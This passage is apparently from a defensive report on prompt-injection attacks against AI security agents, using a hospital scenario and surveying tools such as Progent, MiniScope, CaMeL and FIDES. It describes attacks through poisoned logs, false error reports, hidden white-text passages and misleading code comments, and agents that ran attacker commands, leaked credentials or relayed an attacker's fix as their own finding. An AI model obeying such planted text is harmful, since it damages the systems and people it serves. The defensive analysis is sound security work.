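In the Datadog attack, an attacker uses a Datadog key, which companies often leave visible in their web pages, to plant a false error report that presents a command as the fix. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a test in which Claude Code ran the command, which sent out secrets and cloud credentials.

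A third attack went through two agents. Sentry, a service that collects software errors, has its own AI agent, Seer. Seer read a false error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor then relied on that finding and ran the attacker's code. A hospital with one agent that summarises and another that acts would face the same risk, because the summary may not show who first proposed the action.

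Tenet told Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry about the attacks in June. The press accounts give only Tenet's version of the companies' position, which is that they fixed what they could but acknowledge that they cannot fix the underlying problem at their end. Sentry had responded to an earlier Tenet report, on a related attack named Agentjacking, by adding a content filter, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026). VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* adds that Sentry called the issue "technically not defensible" and left the remedy to the companies that make the models. Microsoft similarly decided that an injection through Windows event logs, reported by the security company LevelBlue, did not meet its threshold for immediate repair.

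These companies have a point, since a log that altered what an intruder typed would be less useful as evidence. But their answers leave any organisation that connects an agent to such a log to manage the risk itself.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) points out that all the reported Ghostjacking attacks were controlled laboratory tests. In the earlier Agentjacking work, AI coding assistants at more than 100 companies ran test code from Tenet's researchers.

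Criminals have tried to mislead AI systems that do security work. In March 2026, Cloudflare found scripts on its platform with comments designed to persuade an AI reviewer that the code was harmless. Its researchers then added similar comments to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models on them (*Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors*, 2026). As few as 20 comments reduced the most vulnerable model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. With very large numbers of comments, some models became more likely to flag the scripts again.

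Across all seven models, detection fell to 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of the file. The comments may not account for the whole drop, because files with such a small share of comments are usually large, and the models caught only 12–18% of files over 3 MB with or without comments.

A presentation at Black Hat Asia 2026, another security conference, also describes injections aimed at AI-based analysis. One example was meant to keep Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, out of an AI-written summary. Like Cloudflare's case, this was an attempt to suppress a warning. Neither account describes a criminal making a security agent isolate a machine or change a firewall.

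### Why access checks and filters miss these attacks

When an agent asks Cloudflare to change a DNS setting, Cloudflare checks whether the agent's credential is genuine and whether it permits the change. In a Ghostjacking attack, the credential passes both checks. Neither check can detect that a stranger's blocked request prompted the change, just as Hardy's operating system could not detect that the compiler was overwriting the bills at a user's request. Security software on the machine has the same limitation because it treats the agent's actions as authorised. Stronger passwords or shorter-lived credentials would not help, because the attacker doesn't need to steal any credentials.

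Filters that look for hostile text can help against crude attempts. Pasquini and colleagues tested three such filters on their own attack. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the injected passages, while the research system DataSentinel caught 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean text. The researchers attribute the failures to the difference in meaning between their text and ordinary injections. Their text presents a false diagnosis and a matching repair, with no order to abandon the task.

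Even a much better filter leaves a risk, because attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose a filter stops 95% of injected log entries and half of the rest change what the agent does. Each entry then has a 2.5% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of *n* entries succeeds would be

1 − 0.975ⁿ,

which passes 50% at 28 entries and reaches 92% at 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that catches a sentence once will probably catch it again. But an attacker can vary the wording, and he can rehearse. Tenet used one AI agent to write an attack on another, and each refusal helped the first agent find wording that the second would accept. An outsider would rarely see the hospital's agent refuse, but he could practise on the same model elsewhere.

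### A hidden request in the hospital's report

The facts in the hospital's threat report are correct, but the agent reads a copy on a website that reposts such reports. Somebody has added a passage to that copy in white text on a white background. It lists isolating the login server, which checks every employee's password, as the first step of the recommended response. An analyst looking at the page would not see the passage, but the agent receives it with the rest of the text.

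The attacker does not know the name of the hospital's login server, but the agent finds it in the inventory, just as Pasquini's agents filled in details for their attacker. If the agent then isolates the server, staff at 4,000 workstations may be unable to sign in. The passage is not evidence that the server is infected, because every reader of that page gets the same text. The following permissions and rules would let the request succeed.

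| Permission or rule | What it contributes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may read the full text of outside web pages | The passage reaches the model | This route closes, but emails and log fields remain |
| The agent may search the inventory | The agent learns the server's name | The attack fails unless the attacker knows the name or the agent finds it elsewhere |
| The isolation tool covers servers as well as workstations | The agent can reach the login server | The tool refuses the call |
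| The agent may isolate machines without approval | The action takes effect at once | A person sees the request first, with the agent's explanation |
| The policy gate accepts a report as enough evidence | The gate allows the call | The gate requires evidence from the server itself |

Requiring evidence from the server works only if outsiders cannot write that evidence. The login server's own log contains usernames that strangers have typed, so an attacker could plant false supporting evidence there as well. Dempsey (2026), in *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands*, advises organisations to list every source that outsiders can write to, including security logs, and to limit what agents may do in response to that data. For the login server, the gate could require the EDR software's own record of which program opened a network connection, and ignore any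 names or messages in that record that an outsider could have chosen.

A different passage in the same report could do harm even if the agent had no isolation tool and could only read the report and close alerts. It might describe the listed address as a known source of false alarms, so that the agent closes the alerts for the 24 workstations that contacted the address. The infected workstations would then stay on the network.

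## Limiting the agent's identity, tools and data

Although the hospital cannot control what strangers write in its logs and reports, it can limit what the agent is able to do after reading them. A grant of access specifies which account the agent uses, how it proves its identity, which tools it may call and with what arguments, which data it may read, and when the access ends.

### An account of its own

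Microsoft's July 2026 guidance recommends giving an agent a dedicated account with a stated purpose and a named human owner, although the quickest setup is to let it use the account of whichever analyst is asking. Microsoft warns that teams often leave unclear whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture. They discover the problem during an incident, when the logs show which tool ran but not who authorised it.

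| | Agent borrows the analyst's account | Agent has its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Everything the analyst may do, including things no investigation needs | Only what the hospital grants |
| Audit trail | The analyst's name appears on the agent's actions | The agent's name appears, and a separate field can name the person who asked |
| Stopping the agent in a hurry | Locks the analyst out too | Leaves staff accounts working |
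| A request from a junior analyst | The agent can do no more than the junior analyst | The agent may do things the junior analyst may not |

A separate account has the weakness listed in the last row, which makes the agent a confused deputy for the hospital's own staff. A junior analyst who isn't allowed to isolate machines could ask the agent to do it, and the EDR system would have only the agent's valid account to check. The policy gate can prevent this by allowing a requested action only if both the agent and the person asking have the right to take it. When an alert starts the agent, there is no person making a request, so the agent's own rights are the only limit.

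A separate account can still gain rights nobody intended. If an administrator adds it to a group called "security analysts", it also gets any rights the group is given later. Microsoft describes a similar problem, in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, then asks it to fix what it finds and grants more access than the fix requires. Microsoft also advises reviewing an agent's permissions together, because access to email, files, tickets and code may look harmless when each is reviewed separately.

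Rights can also spread between agents. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a confused-deputy attack in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, in which a message from one agent makes another misuse its tools. One defence, from *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), is to set a limit on authority for the whole task before the model reads any outside text. Any helper agent then receives only rights that fall within that limit.

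Microsoft wants each audit record to include the agent, its role and scope, the resource, the action, the time, any person the agent acted for, and an identifier that links the agent's decision to the resulting change. The hospital should also record which report or log entry prompted the action, because access checks can't identify this in a Ghostjacking attack.

### Short-lived credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that proves an account's identity. If a token expires after 30 minutes, a thief who copies it has little time to use it. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's account stable and setting time limits on its tokens and temporary roles.

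The agent is safer still if it never holds the real credential. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a session token that works only with MiniScope's permission checker, which attaches the real credential after it allows a call. An injected passage therefore cannot make the agent reveal the firewall's password, but it can still make the agent request a permitted call, which the checker will forward.

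### Tools and their arguments

An agent with no tool for disabling accounts cannot disable one directly, whatever it reads. But a list of allowed tools does not limit what the agent uses each tool on, so the hospital also needs rules about arguments. Arguments are the values the agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as the name of the machine to isolate.

Common software for building agents leaves these rules to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three restrict which tools an agent can call, but none checks whether the values in a call are authorised. They may check that an account number has the right format, but a criminal's account number would also pass that check.

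Mellafe Zuvic then ran a simulated payment call that redirected money to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code executed the call, but ScopeGate, which checks each call against an operator's rules, refused it. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could see the reasons for earlier refusals. It allowed all ten legitimate calls, but with so few trials, its true rate of wrongly refusing legitimate calls could still be as high as about 30%.

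An early version of ScopeGate rejected payments that exceeded a limit, but it let through the special value NaN ("not a number"), which does not count as greater than anything. The hospital could make a similar mistake with its firewall. A rule against blocking internal addresses might allow a block on 0.0.0.0/0, the range that covers every IPv4 address, because the range is not itself an internal address. The gate should accept a single external address and refuse everything else.

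A value can satisfy the argument rules and still be wrong. The blood-test laboratory has an external address, so the firewall rule would allow the agent to block it unless the hospital has put that address on the protected list. Rules that check each call separately also don't prevent the agent from isolating every workstation, one at a time, so the gate has to count the isolations.

Excess permissions are common. *SkillScope* (2026) reports 6,590 over-privileged packages among 68,312 "skills", which are sets of instructions and code that extend an agent. The choice of model also matters. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for flagship models. A hospital might choose a cheaper model to sort thousands of alerts.

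### Readable data

An injected passage can make the agent leak what it reads, so its permissions have to limit data as well as tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats data as a separate level of least privilege, where a tool limits how much of a result reaches the model and masks sensitive fields. For example, the hospital's log search could return only the matching entries and replace patients' names with labels.

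Many products do not offer limits this fine. They use OAuth, a protocol that lets one application use a person's account in another without the password, and bundle permissions into "scopes". *OAuthHub* (2026) gives the example of Slack's add-on for Google Drive, which can see, edit, create and delete all of a user's files, although it only needs to create files and change sharing settings. Where a product's scopes are too broad, the hospital has to put its own filter between the product and the agent. Even a good filter passes on some private material, because the entries that matter to an investigation include employees' browsing and email.

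### Expiry at the end of the task

Microsoft points out that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping to least privilege over the whole life of a grant. An agent that keeps a right after its last legitimate use may pass every check, but an attacker can exploit that right through the next hostile log entry the agent reads.

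The expiry of a permission does not undo what the agent did with it. A firewall block stays in place after the agent loses the right to make blocks, so the gate or an analyst must keep the right to lift it.

### Why the minimum is hard to know in advance

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can choose permissions beforehand and a reviewer can check the code to see whether it needs them. An agent works from a request in ordinary language, which may be vague and may change, so a reviewer has no fixed program to check.

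In the paper's example, a user of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent could only open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The system could erase the agent's context and work out new permissions, which is secure but loses what the agent has learned. Otherwise, it must extend the permissions while the context contains text from strangers, who may have written it to influence which permissions are added.

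During an investigation, an agent repeatedly needs access that the original request did not mention. Suppose an analyst asks whether the criminal group in the report has reached the hospital. The request does not mention mailboxes, but the evidence leads from a domain to a word processor to an email. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimum set a task requires, and acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance.

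A task may also have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where either of two permissions would be enough and neither includes the other. The hospital's agent could trace the email through the mail server's delivery log, which shows senders and subjects for all staff, or through one employee's mailbox, which shows everything that person received. Least privilege does not determine which to grant, so the hospital has to decide which is the worse intrusion on staff privacy.

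### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the permissions for each task and uses ordinary code to limit the effects of the model's mistakes. Before the agent starts, the model reads only the user's request and the list of tools. It then writes rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

After each tool call, the model decides whether the rules might need to change, without seeing the tool's result. If they might, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows. A solver, which is a program that checks logical statements, tests whether the proposed policy *P*′ satisfies

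*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that it allows nothing new. If so, Progent applies it automatically. If not, the update needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions. Progent could thus narrow the hospital agent's endpoint queries to the 24 workstations that contacted the address, but adding a mailbox would require approval.

The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of simulated tasks with prompt injections, mostly using GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents did their ordinary work about as well as before. In these runs, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone cut the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written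 before the agent had read anything hostile.

When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded, but that result assumes the reviewer reliably rejects malicious recipients. Only 6% of updates were expansions, but the researchers had allowed common read-only tools from the start. An investigating agent that had to ask for each new source of data would probably need approval more often. Progent also adds at least one model call after each tool call, which takes time and money.

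Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions or affects only what the agent writes, such as a false summary that plays down an infection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies and that hostile tool results may cause a policy update to loosen permissions. The solver detects any loosening, but whoever approves the update still has to reject it.

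Mellafe Zuvic would not let a model write the rules, even offline, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule that governs it. Progent lets a model write rules, but people can also write general rules that apply to every task, and the model's rules cannot permit anything these forbid. The hospital could make "never isolate a server" a general rule and let a model narrow the agent's access further for each case.

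### MiniScope

MiniScope calculates permissions without a language model. It takes from each service's public documentation the calls that each OAuth scope allows, and ranks one scope above another if it allows all the same calls and more. When the agent submits a plan, a solver chooses the scopes that cover every planned call while minimising

∑ cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ,

where *x*ᵥ is 1 if MiniScope requests scope *v* and 0 if it does not. The cost of a scope is the number of calls it allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse answer. If two calls each have a narrowest scope that allows four calls, and a third scope allows five including both, the separate choices cost 8 and the joint choice costs 5.

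The user can allow a new scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it. MiniScope discards session permissions when the session ends.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, and found that it made the agent 1–6% slower. When they asked language models to choose the permissions instead, proprietary models chose the smallest set for 70–83% of requests and open models for 20–34%, at an estimated extra cost of $0.063 per request. The solver also identified six real connectors with more access than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

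MiniScope finds the least privilege that the agent's plan needs, but hostile text can change the plan. In one of the paper's examples, an email tells the agent to reply and then delete the email. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope determines that this requires full access to Gmail, and the user has to notice and refuse. MiniScope also does not restrict the arguments of tool calls within a scope that the user has already granted. If the hospital's EDR product had one scope for isolating any machine, MiniScope could not stop the agent from isolating the medication server, whereas a Progent rule could.

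### A theory of least autonomy

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, analyses what several agents can do in combination. The theory arranges an organisation's resources in a tree, with departments as branches. For two actions *a* and *b* on different resources, it defines the distance

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources (0 at the top of the tree), and *F* rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of 0. Parisel calls *d* a "compositional blast radius", though it measures how far apart the resources are, not how much damage a wrong action does.

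One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The theory counts this influence only if the greatest distance between the relevant actions of the two agents reaches a threshold, θ. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. A system satisfies least autonomy under three conditions:

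- No two actions in any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a set limit, τ.
- The organisation has explicitly allowed every link of influence.
- No group of agents can "collude", which requires no intent. Collusion exists if an agent can influence another whose access it approves, if an agent can influence the one that approves its own access, or if a chain of influence connects areas that the organisation wants to keep apart.

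The main result is that lowering θ or adding agents to a group never removes a finding of collusion, because the agents and links that produced it remain. A team that finds no collusion at θ = 0 therefore does not need to test higher values. However, raising θ can remove a finding even though no permissions have changed.

Parts of the theory fit incident response well. When Sentry's agent passed an attacker's fix to Cursor, one agent's output became another's reason to act, a link that would need explicit permission under the theory. The theory would also flag a security agent that supplies the evidence a second agent uses to approve its isolations. But the graph contains only the organisation's agents, while the original text may come from a stranger who typed it into a login page. The hospital could add outsiders to the graph as one more agent, with write access to every field they can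 fill.

The distance measure fits less well. Suppose the agent can read sensitive records from both a clinical and an office server, which share only the top of the tree. With *F* = 1.75, the distance is 0.875, above the limit of 0.5 in Parisel's worked example. The agent fails because its job covers the whole hospital. If the hospital instead models its SIEM as a single resource, reading the same records through the SIEM gives a distance of 0.

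The distance between reading the medication server's records and disconnecting that server is also 0. Parisel acknowledges that the measure ignores the type of operation, and that the theory omits availability, time and delays in revoking access. These factors matter a great deal when the likely harm is a disconnected server and the grant lasts an hour. Parisel gives a worked example but doesn't test the theory on a real organisation's permissions. For now, the theory is more useful for finding risky connections between agents than for limiting containment actions.

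### When narrow access hides the intruder

An investigating agent with too little access may miss the attack. If the hospital's agent could search only the machines named in an alert, it might declare an incident over while the intruder was still working from another machine.

Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's basic role small, expanding it for a specific piece of work and reducing it automatically afterwards. It also recommends separate roles for gathering evidence and making changes, so the hospital can expand what the agent reads without expanding what it can block. Log searches change nothing on the network, and an investigation may need logs from any part of it, so the hospital has good reason to give the basic role broad search access and reserve temporary extensions for more private material.

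Suppose the EDR system shows that a document emailed to an employee started the infection. The gate could give the agent access to that employee's mailbox for one hour, limit access to messages from the previous two days, and log each message the agent reads. It should first require an EDR record that links the employee's machine to the case, because otherwise an attacker could use a sentence in a threat report to send the agent to any mailbox. While the agent has access, the gate can block outside lookups so that the agent can't leak private mail through them.

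Extensions still cause delays, and the gate will sometimes refuse a legitimate one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false denials, user burden and latency as well as attacks prevented. The agent should list refused searches in its findings so that readers don't assume those searches were run and found nothing.

### The hospital's grant

The hospital writes the following policy, and its gate enforces it.

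| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent uses its own account, which the head of the SOC owns. If a person makes a request, both that person and the agent must have the right to the action. |
| Credentials | The gate holds them. The agent gets a session token that lasts 30 minutes and works for one investigation. |
| Log search | All SIEM logs, with patients' names masked. |
| Endpoint query and inventory lookup | All machines, read only. |
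| Mailboxes | None by default. One mailbox for one hour if EDR evidence links its owner to the case. |
| Firewall block | One external address per call, never an address on the protected list. Each block expires after 24 hours. |
| Machine isolation | Workstations only, and no more than ten at a time. |
| Tickets | The agent may add findings but not edit or delete them. |
| Its own permissions and logs | The agent may not change either, or the inventory. |
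| Any other change | The gate refuses it until the hospital adds a rule. |
| End | All access ends when the case closes, or after eight hours. |

The inventory is listed with permissions and logs because the gate uses it to tell workstations from servers. If the agent could edit the inventory, an injected passage could make the agent relabel the medication server as a workstation and then isolate it. The hospital also has to check the labels itself, since a computer listed as a workstation may control a scanner or another device that patients depend on.

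Under this policy, the hidden request to isolate the login server fails, however convincing its wording. The agent cannot close the alerts for the 24 workstations, but it can still write a misleading note about them. It can also isolate ten of the 20 clean workstations at once, because the policy defines what the agent may do but not what evidence or approval each action needs.

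## Keeping the part that reads apart from the part that acts

The hospital's policy limits the agent only if something other than the language model enforces it, because a persuasive enough report might lead the model to ignore an instruction such as "never isolate a server." The part of the system that has read outside text may therefore only propose an action, and the policy gate decides whether the action runs.

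Christodorescu and colleagues explain the reason using the trusted computing base, a computer security term for the components that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. These components behave predictably in an operating system, but a language model does not. If a model refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% it lets through.

Early measurements support the division. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on defences that rely on the model to resist hostile text almost never succeeded at first, but succeeded more than 90% of the time once attackers adapted. With rules enforced outside the model, the success rate was 4.2% before attackers adapted and 2.6% afterwards. These last two figures are preliminary and come from one defence on one open model.

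### One proposal, step by step

Suppose the agent finds that a word processor on workstation WS-0417 started the program that contacted the criminals' address, and it proposes to isolate that workstation. The proposal goes to the gate as a short record with fixed fields for the action, the target and the supporting log entries.

1. It compares the record with a schema, which describes the fields a valid proposal must have. The action has to be on the hospital's list, and the target has to have the form of a machine name. The gate discards anything else without guessing what the model meant.
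2. It looks up the target in the inventory, which lists WS-0417 as a workstation. It would refuse a server at this point.
3. It checks the protected list, to which the hospital has added the workstations that control scanners and other medical equipment.
4. It counts the machines that the agent has already isolated. If there are nine, this one makes ten and the gate continues. An eleventh would have to wait for a person.
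5. It attaches the credential, sends the command to the EDR system, and records the proposal, the result of each check and the system's reply.

Some actions also need a person's approval before the last step.

The gate must execute exactly the values it checked. *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that copies a call's arguments before checking them and uses only the copy afterwards, so the agent cannot change the target between the check and the execution. The gate must also count pending isolations as well as completed ones, or two proposals that arrive together could both be approved as the tenth.

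The agent must have no way around the gate, a requirement known as complete mediation. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that complete mediation is difficult when an agent works through a web browser, because rules about clicks and keystrokes are too far removed from their effects. If the hospital's agent operated the firewall through its web console, the gate would receive mouse positions instead of a request to block an address. The agent therefore needs a tool with a specific purpose, such as blocking one address.

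The gate also needs a default for calls that match no rule. Ji and colleagues' policy engine can allow a call, deny it or ask the user, and it allows any call that matches no rule. The hospital's gate refuses such calls. Otherwise, the agent could use a new tool until someone restricted it.

### A closed list of actions

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues built a gate of this kind into a security operations platform (*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, 2026). Three of the four researchers work for Clone Systems, a security company.

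Their model chooses from six actions: blocking an IP address, killing a process, quarantining a file, deleting a file, disabling a user, and running a script the organisation has prepared. It also supplies the argument, such as the IP address, but it cannot write the command itself. Ordinary code finds the command template for the machine's operating system and inserts the argument.

Before inserting an address into a command, the code checks that it has the exact form of an IPv4 or IPv6 address. It then checks that the finished command uses an approved program and contains no characters that would start a second command. An address followed by a semicolon and a deletion command would fail both checks. The platform also limits how many actions it takes in one cycle and waits before repeating an action on the same target.

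The list prevents the model from inventing commands, but its last entry allows any prepared script, including one that resets the firewall. The organisation therefore has to review each script as carefully as the other five actions.

The platform's second defence is a proxy, built with the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, between the SOC software and the model. Before the main model reads a log entry, a separate model call checks whether the entry contains an attacker's instructions or merely describes an attack. Another call checks the main model's answer for personal data and details of the network.

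The researchers tested the proxy on 200 adversarial inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines.

| | Model alone | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs recognised (recall) | 25.0% | 94.5% |
| Ordinary lines wrongly blocked | 0% | 0.1% |
| Median time per call | 0.31 seconds | 14.14 seconds |

Text that passes the filter needs three model calls in sequence, which accounts for part of the delay. The researchers used a single Apple computer, so better hardware would reduce the times. They also tried putting a small, fast model in front of the proxy to decide which inputs needed the full check. This cut the median time to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58.0%.

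The 94.5% recall is weak evidence that the proxy would catch the attacks a hospital should worry about. Of the 200 inputs, 150 came unchanged from three public collections of jailbreak prompts, which try to make a chatbot produce harmful material. The researchers placed these in text that looked like log entries. The other 50 were prompts from the same collections, disguised with methods such as look-alike letters or Base64 encoding. A request for harmful material is relatively easy to notice in a server log because it is out of place there. The false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues injected are much harder for a filter to recognise. Koutidis and colleagues say they want to stop that attack, but they did not test the proxy against it.

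An intruder could use the filter to hide. The main model never reads a blocked entry, so he could add a crude injection to his own traffic to keep the agent from analysing it. Blocked entries should therefore go to a person. This would create some extra work, since with one false alarm in 1,000 lines, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

### What the live test established

Koutidis and colleagues also ran the whole platform on 54 alerts from three simulated attacks. The model proposed 41 actions. All of them required a person's approval, and none was executed.

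| Simulated attack | Proposals | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 blocks of the attacker's address | Correct action and target |
| Remote command shell | 1 process to kill | Correct action, but the target came from the wrong field of the alert |
| Abuse of a valid account | 4 blocks of the attacker's address | Wrong action, because the right response was to disable the account |

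One of the password-guessing alerts contained an injected instruction, which did not change the model's proposal. That is encouraging, but one alert is little evidence of how often such an instruction would succeed.

The researchers conclude that their controls limited the effects of both kinds of mistake. For the wrong process, they argue that the validator would have rejected the target because it lacked the required form. This is plausible, but the test did not check it, since the platform was set to wait for approval in every case.

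The claim is harder to accept for the account abuse. Each of the four proposals combined a listed action with a well-formed address, so the gate's rules allowed it. If the platform had run unattended, it would have blocked one address and left the stolen account active, and the intruder could have logged in again from another address. The rules would also allow the platform to block the blood-test laboratory's address, for the same reason.

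### Two models and a program

Koutidis's validator checks a value's form but not its origin. Other designs track where the value came from, or prevent outside text from influencing the choice of action.

The simplest approach is for the agent to choose its actions before it reads anything hostile. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls this plan-then-execute. An injection cannot add a step to a fixed plan, but it can still change the inputs to the steps.

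In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but it never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google published in 2025, builds on this pattern. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and can check these records against the organisation's rules before every tool call.

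Suppose an analyst asks which workstations have contacted the address in the hospital's report. The program fetches the report, uses the quarantined model to extract the address, searches the SIEM for it and lists the results. The hidden passage about the login server reaches only the quarantined model, which might return the wrong address but cannot add an isolation step to the program. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally derives the same limit, that an injection cannot add a call, though it can make an answer wrong.

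A wrong answer can still do harm if the program uses it to decide what to do next. Suppose the program closes an alert whenever the quarantined model judges a file harmless. An attacker who controls that judgement can get the alert closed without adding any step to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. It also reports a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which may keep a trusted label on a value even though untrusted data determined how the program set it.

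Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models using a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Results varied widely between models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The test therefore cannot show how much CaMeL adds for the strongest models, although stronger attacks might reveal a difference.

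Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a database of job applicants contained an instruction to email their details to an outsider. The first two agents treated the database entry as data. The coordinating agent then included a summary of the entry in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as a user instruction and sent the email. The Ghostjacking attack through Sentry exploited the same weakness.

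Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending outside data through a separate channel, which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. No attack succeeded after that change.

But CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channel lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to write the program before it receives any data, so it cannot add a step when a result shows that one is needed.

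This is a serious drawback for investigations, where each search depends on the last. The hospital can reduce it by letting its agent plan searches freely and applying the strict separation only to changes. An injection could still misdirect a search, but only within what the agent is allowed to read.

### FIDES and the cost of distrust

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that allows an agent to plan as it goes. FIDES labels all data as trusted or untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents. The planning model can restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list, which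 leaves an attacker almost no room to insert an instruction.

The planning model may also read the variable, but its later output counts as untrusted. Before any action with consequences, ordinary code checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data influenced the choice.

FIDES treats a model's whole output as untrusted if any of its input was, because the influence of a hostile passage is hard to trace. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that conventional programs pass values along paths that software can follow, whereas a language model may paraphrase, summarise or translate what it reads. A sentence in the output may therefore depend on a hostile passage without sharing a word with it.

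Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They found that 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded with the policy checks switched on. The researchers had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields where the benchmark plants its attacks, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right. An organisation that overlooks a field would have less protection. The count excludes attacks that only altered text, such as a summary.

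An ordinary agent with the same checks also stopped the attacks, so the advantage of FIDES is how much work it can still do. The table gives the share of harmless tasks each agent completed.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
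| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES does better with a better model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1. But the policy itself causes some of the losses. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the agent has read the file, its context is untrusted and the checks block the payment. The hospital's agent has the same problem when it reads a threat report.

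Reported losses are smaller for newer systems. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), an enforcement layer on tool calls lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on AgentDojo by 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points, depending on how strict the layer was. PACE lost at most three points across eight benchmarks and had the lowest or tied-lowest attack success in 76 of 79 comparisons. But its formal guarantees do not cover the version that Li, Wang and colleagues tested, which could restore a call that one of its two checks had blocked. The evaluations used different tasks and models, so these figures cannot be used to rank the systems.

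### When the target comes from the report

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL's approach to security operations. Before any tool runs, it checks the privileged model's program against rules about the order of events. For example, the agent must confirm which machine is affected before isolating it, and must eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it opens.

The researchers wrote seven such rules and a plan that broke each one. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often real agents make plans that break such rules. Both systems also blocked 17 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks.

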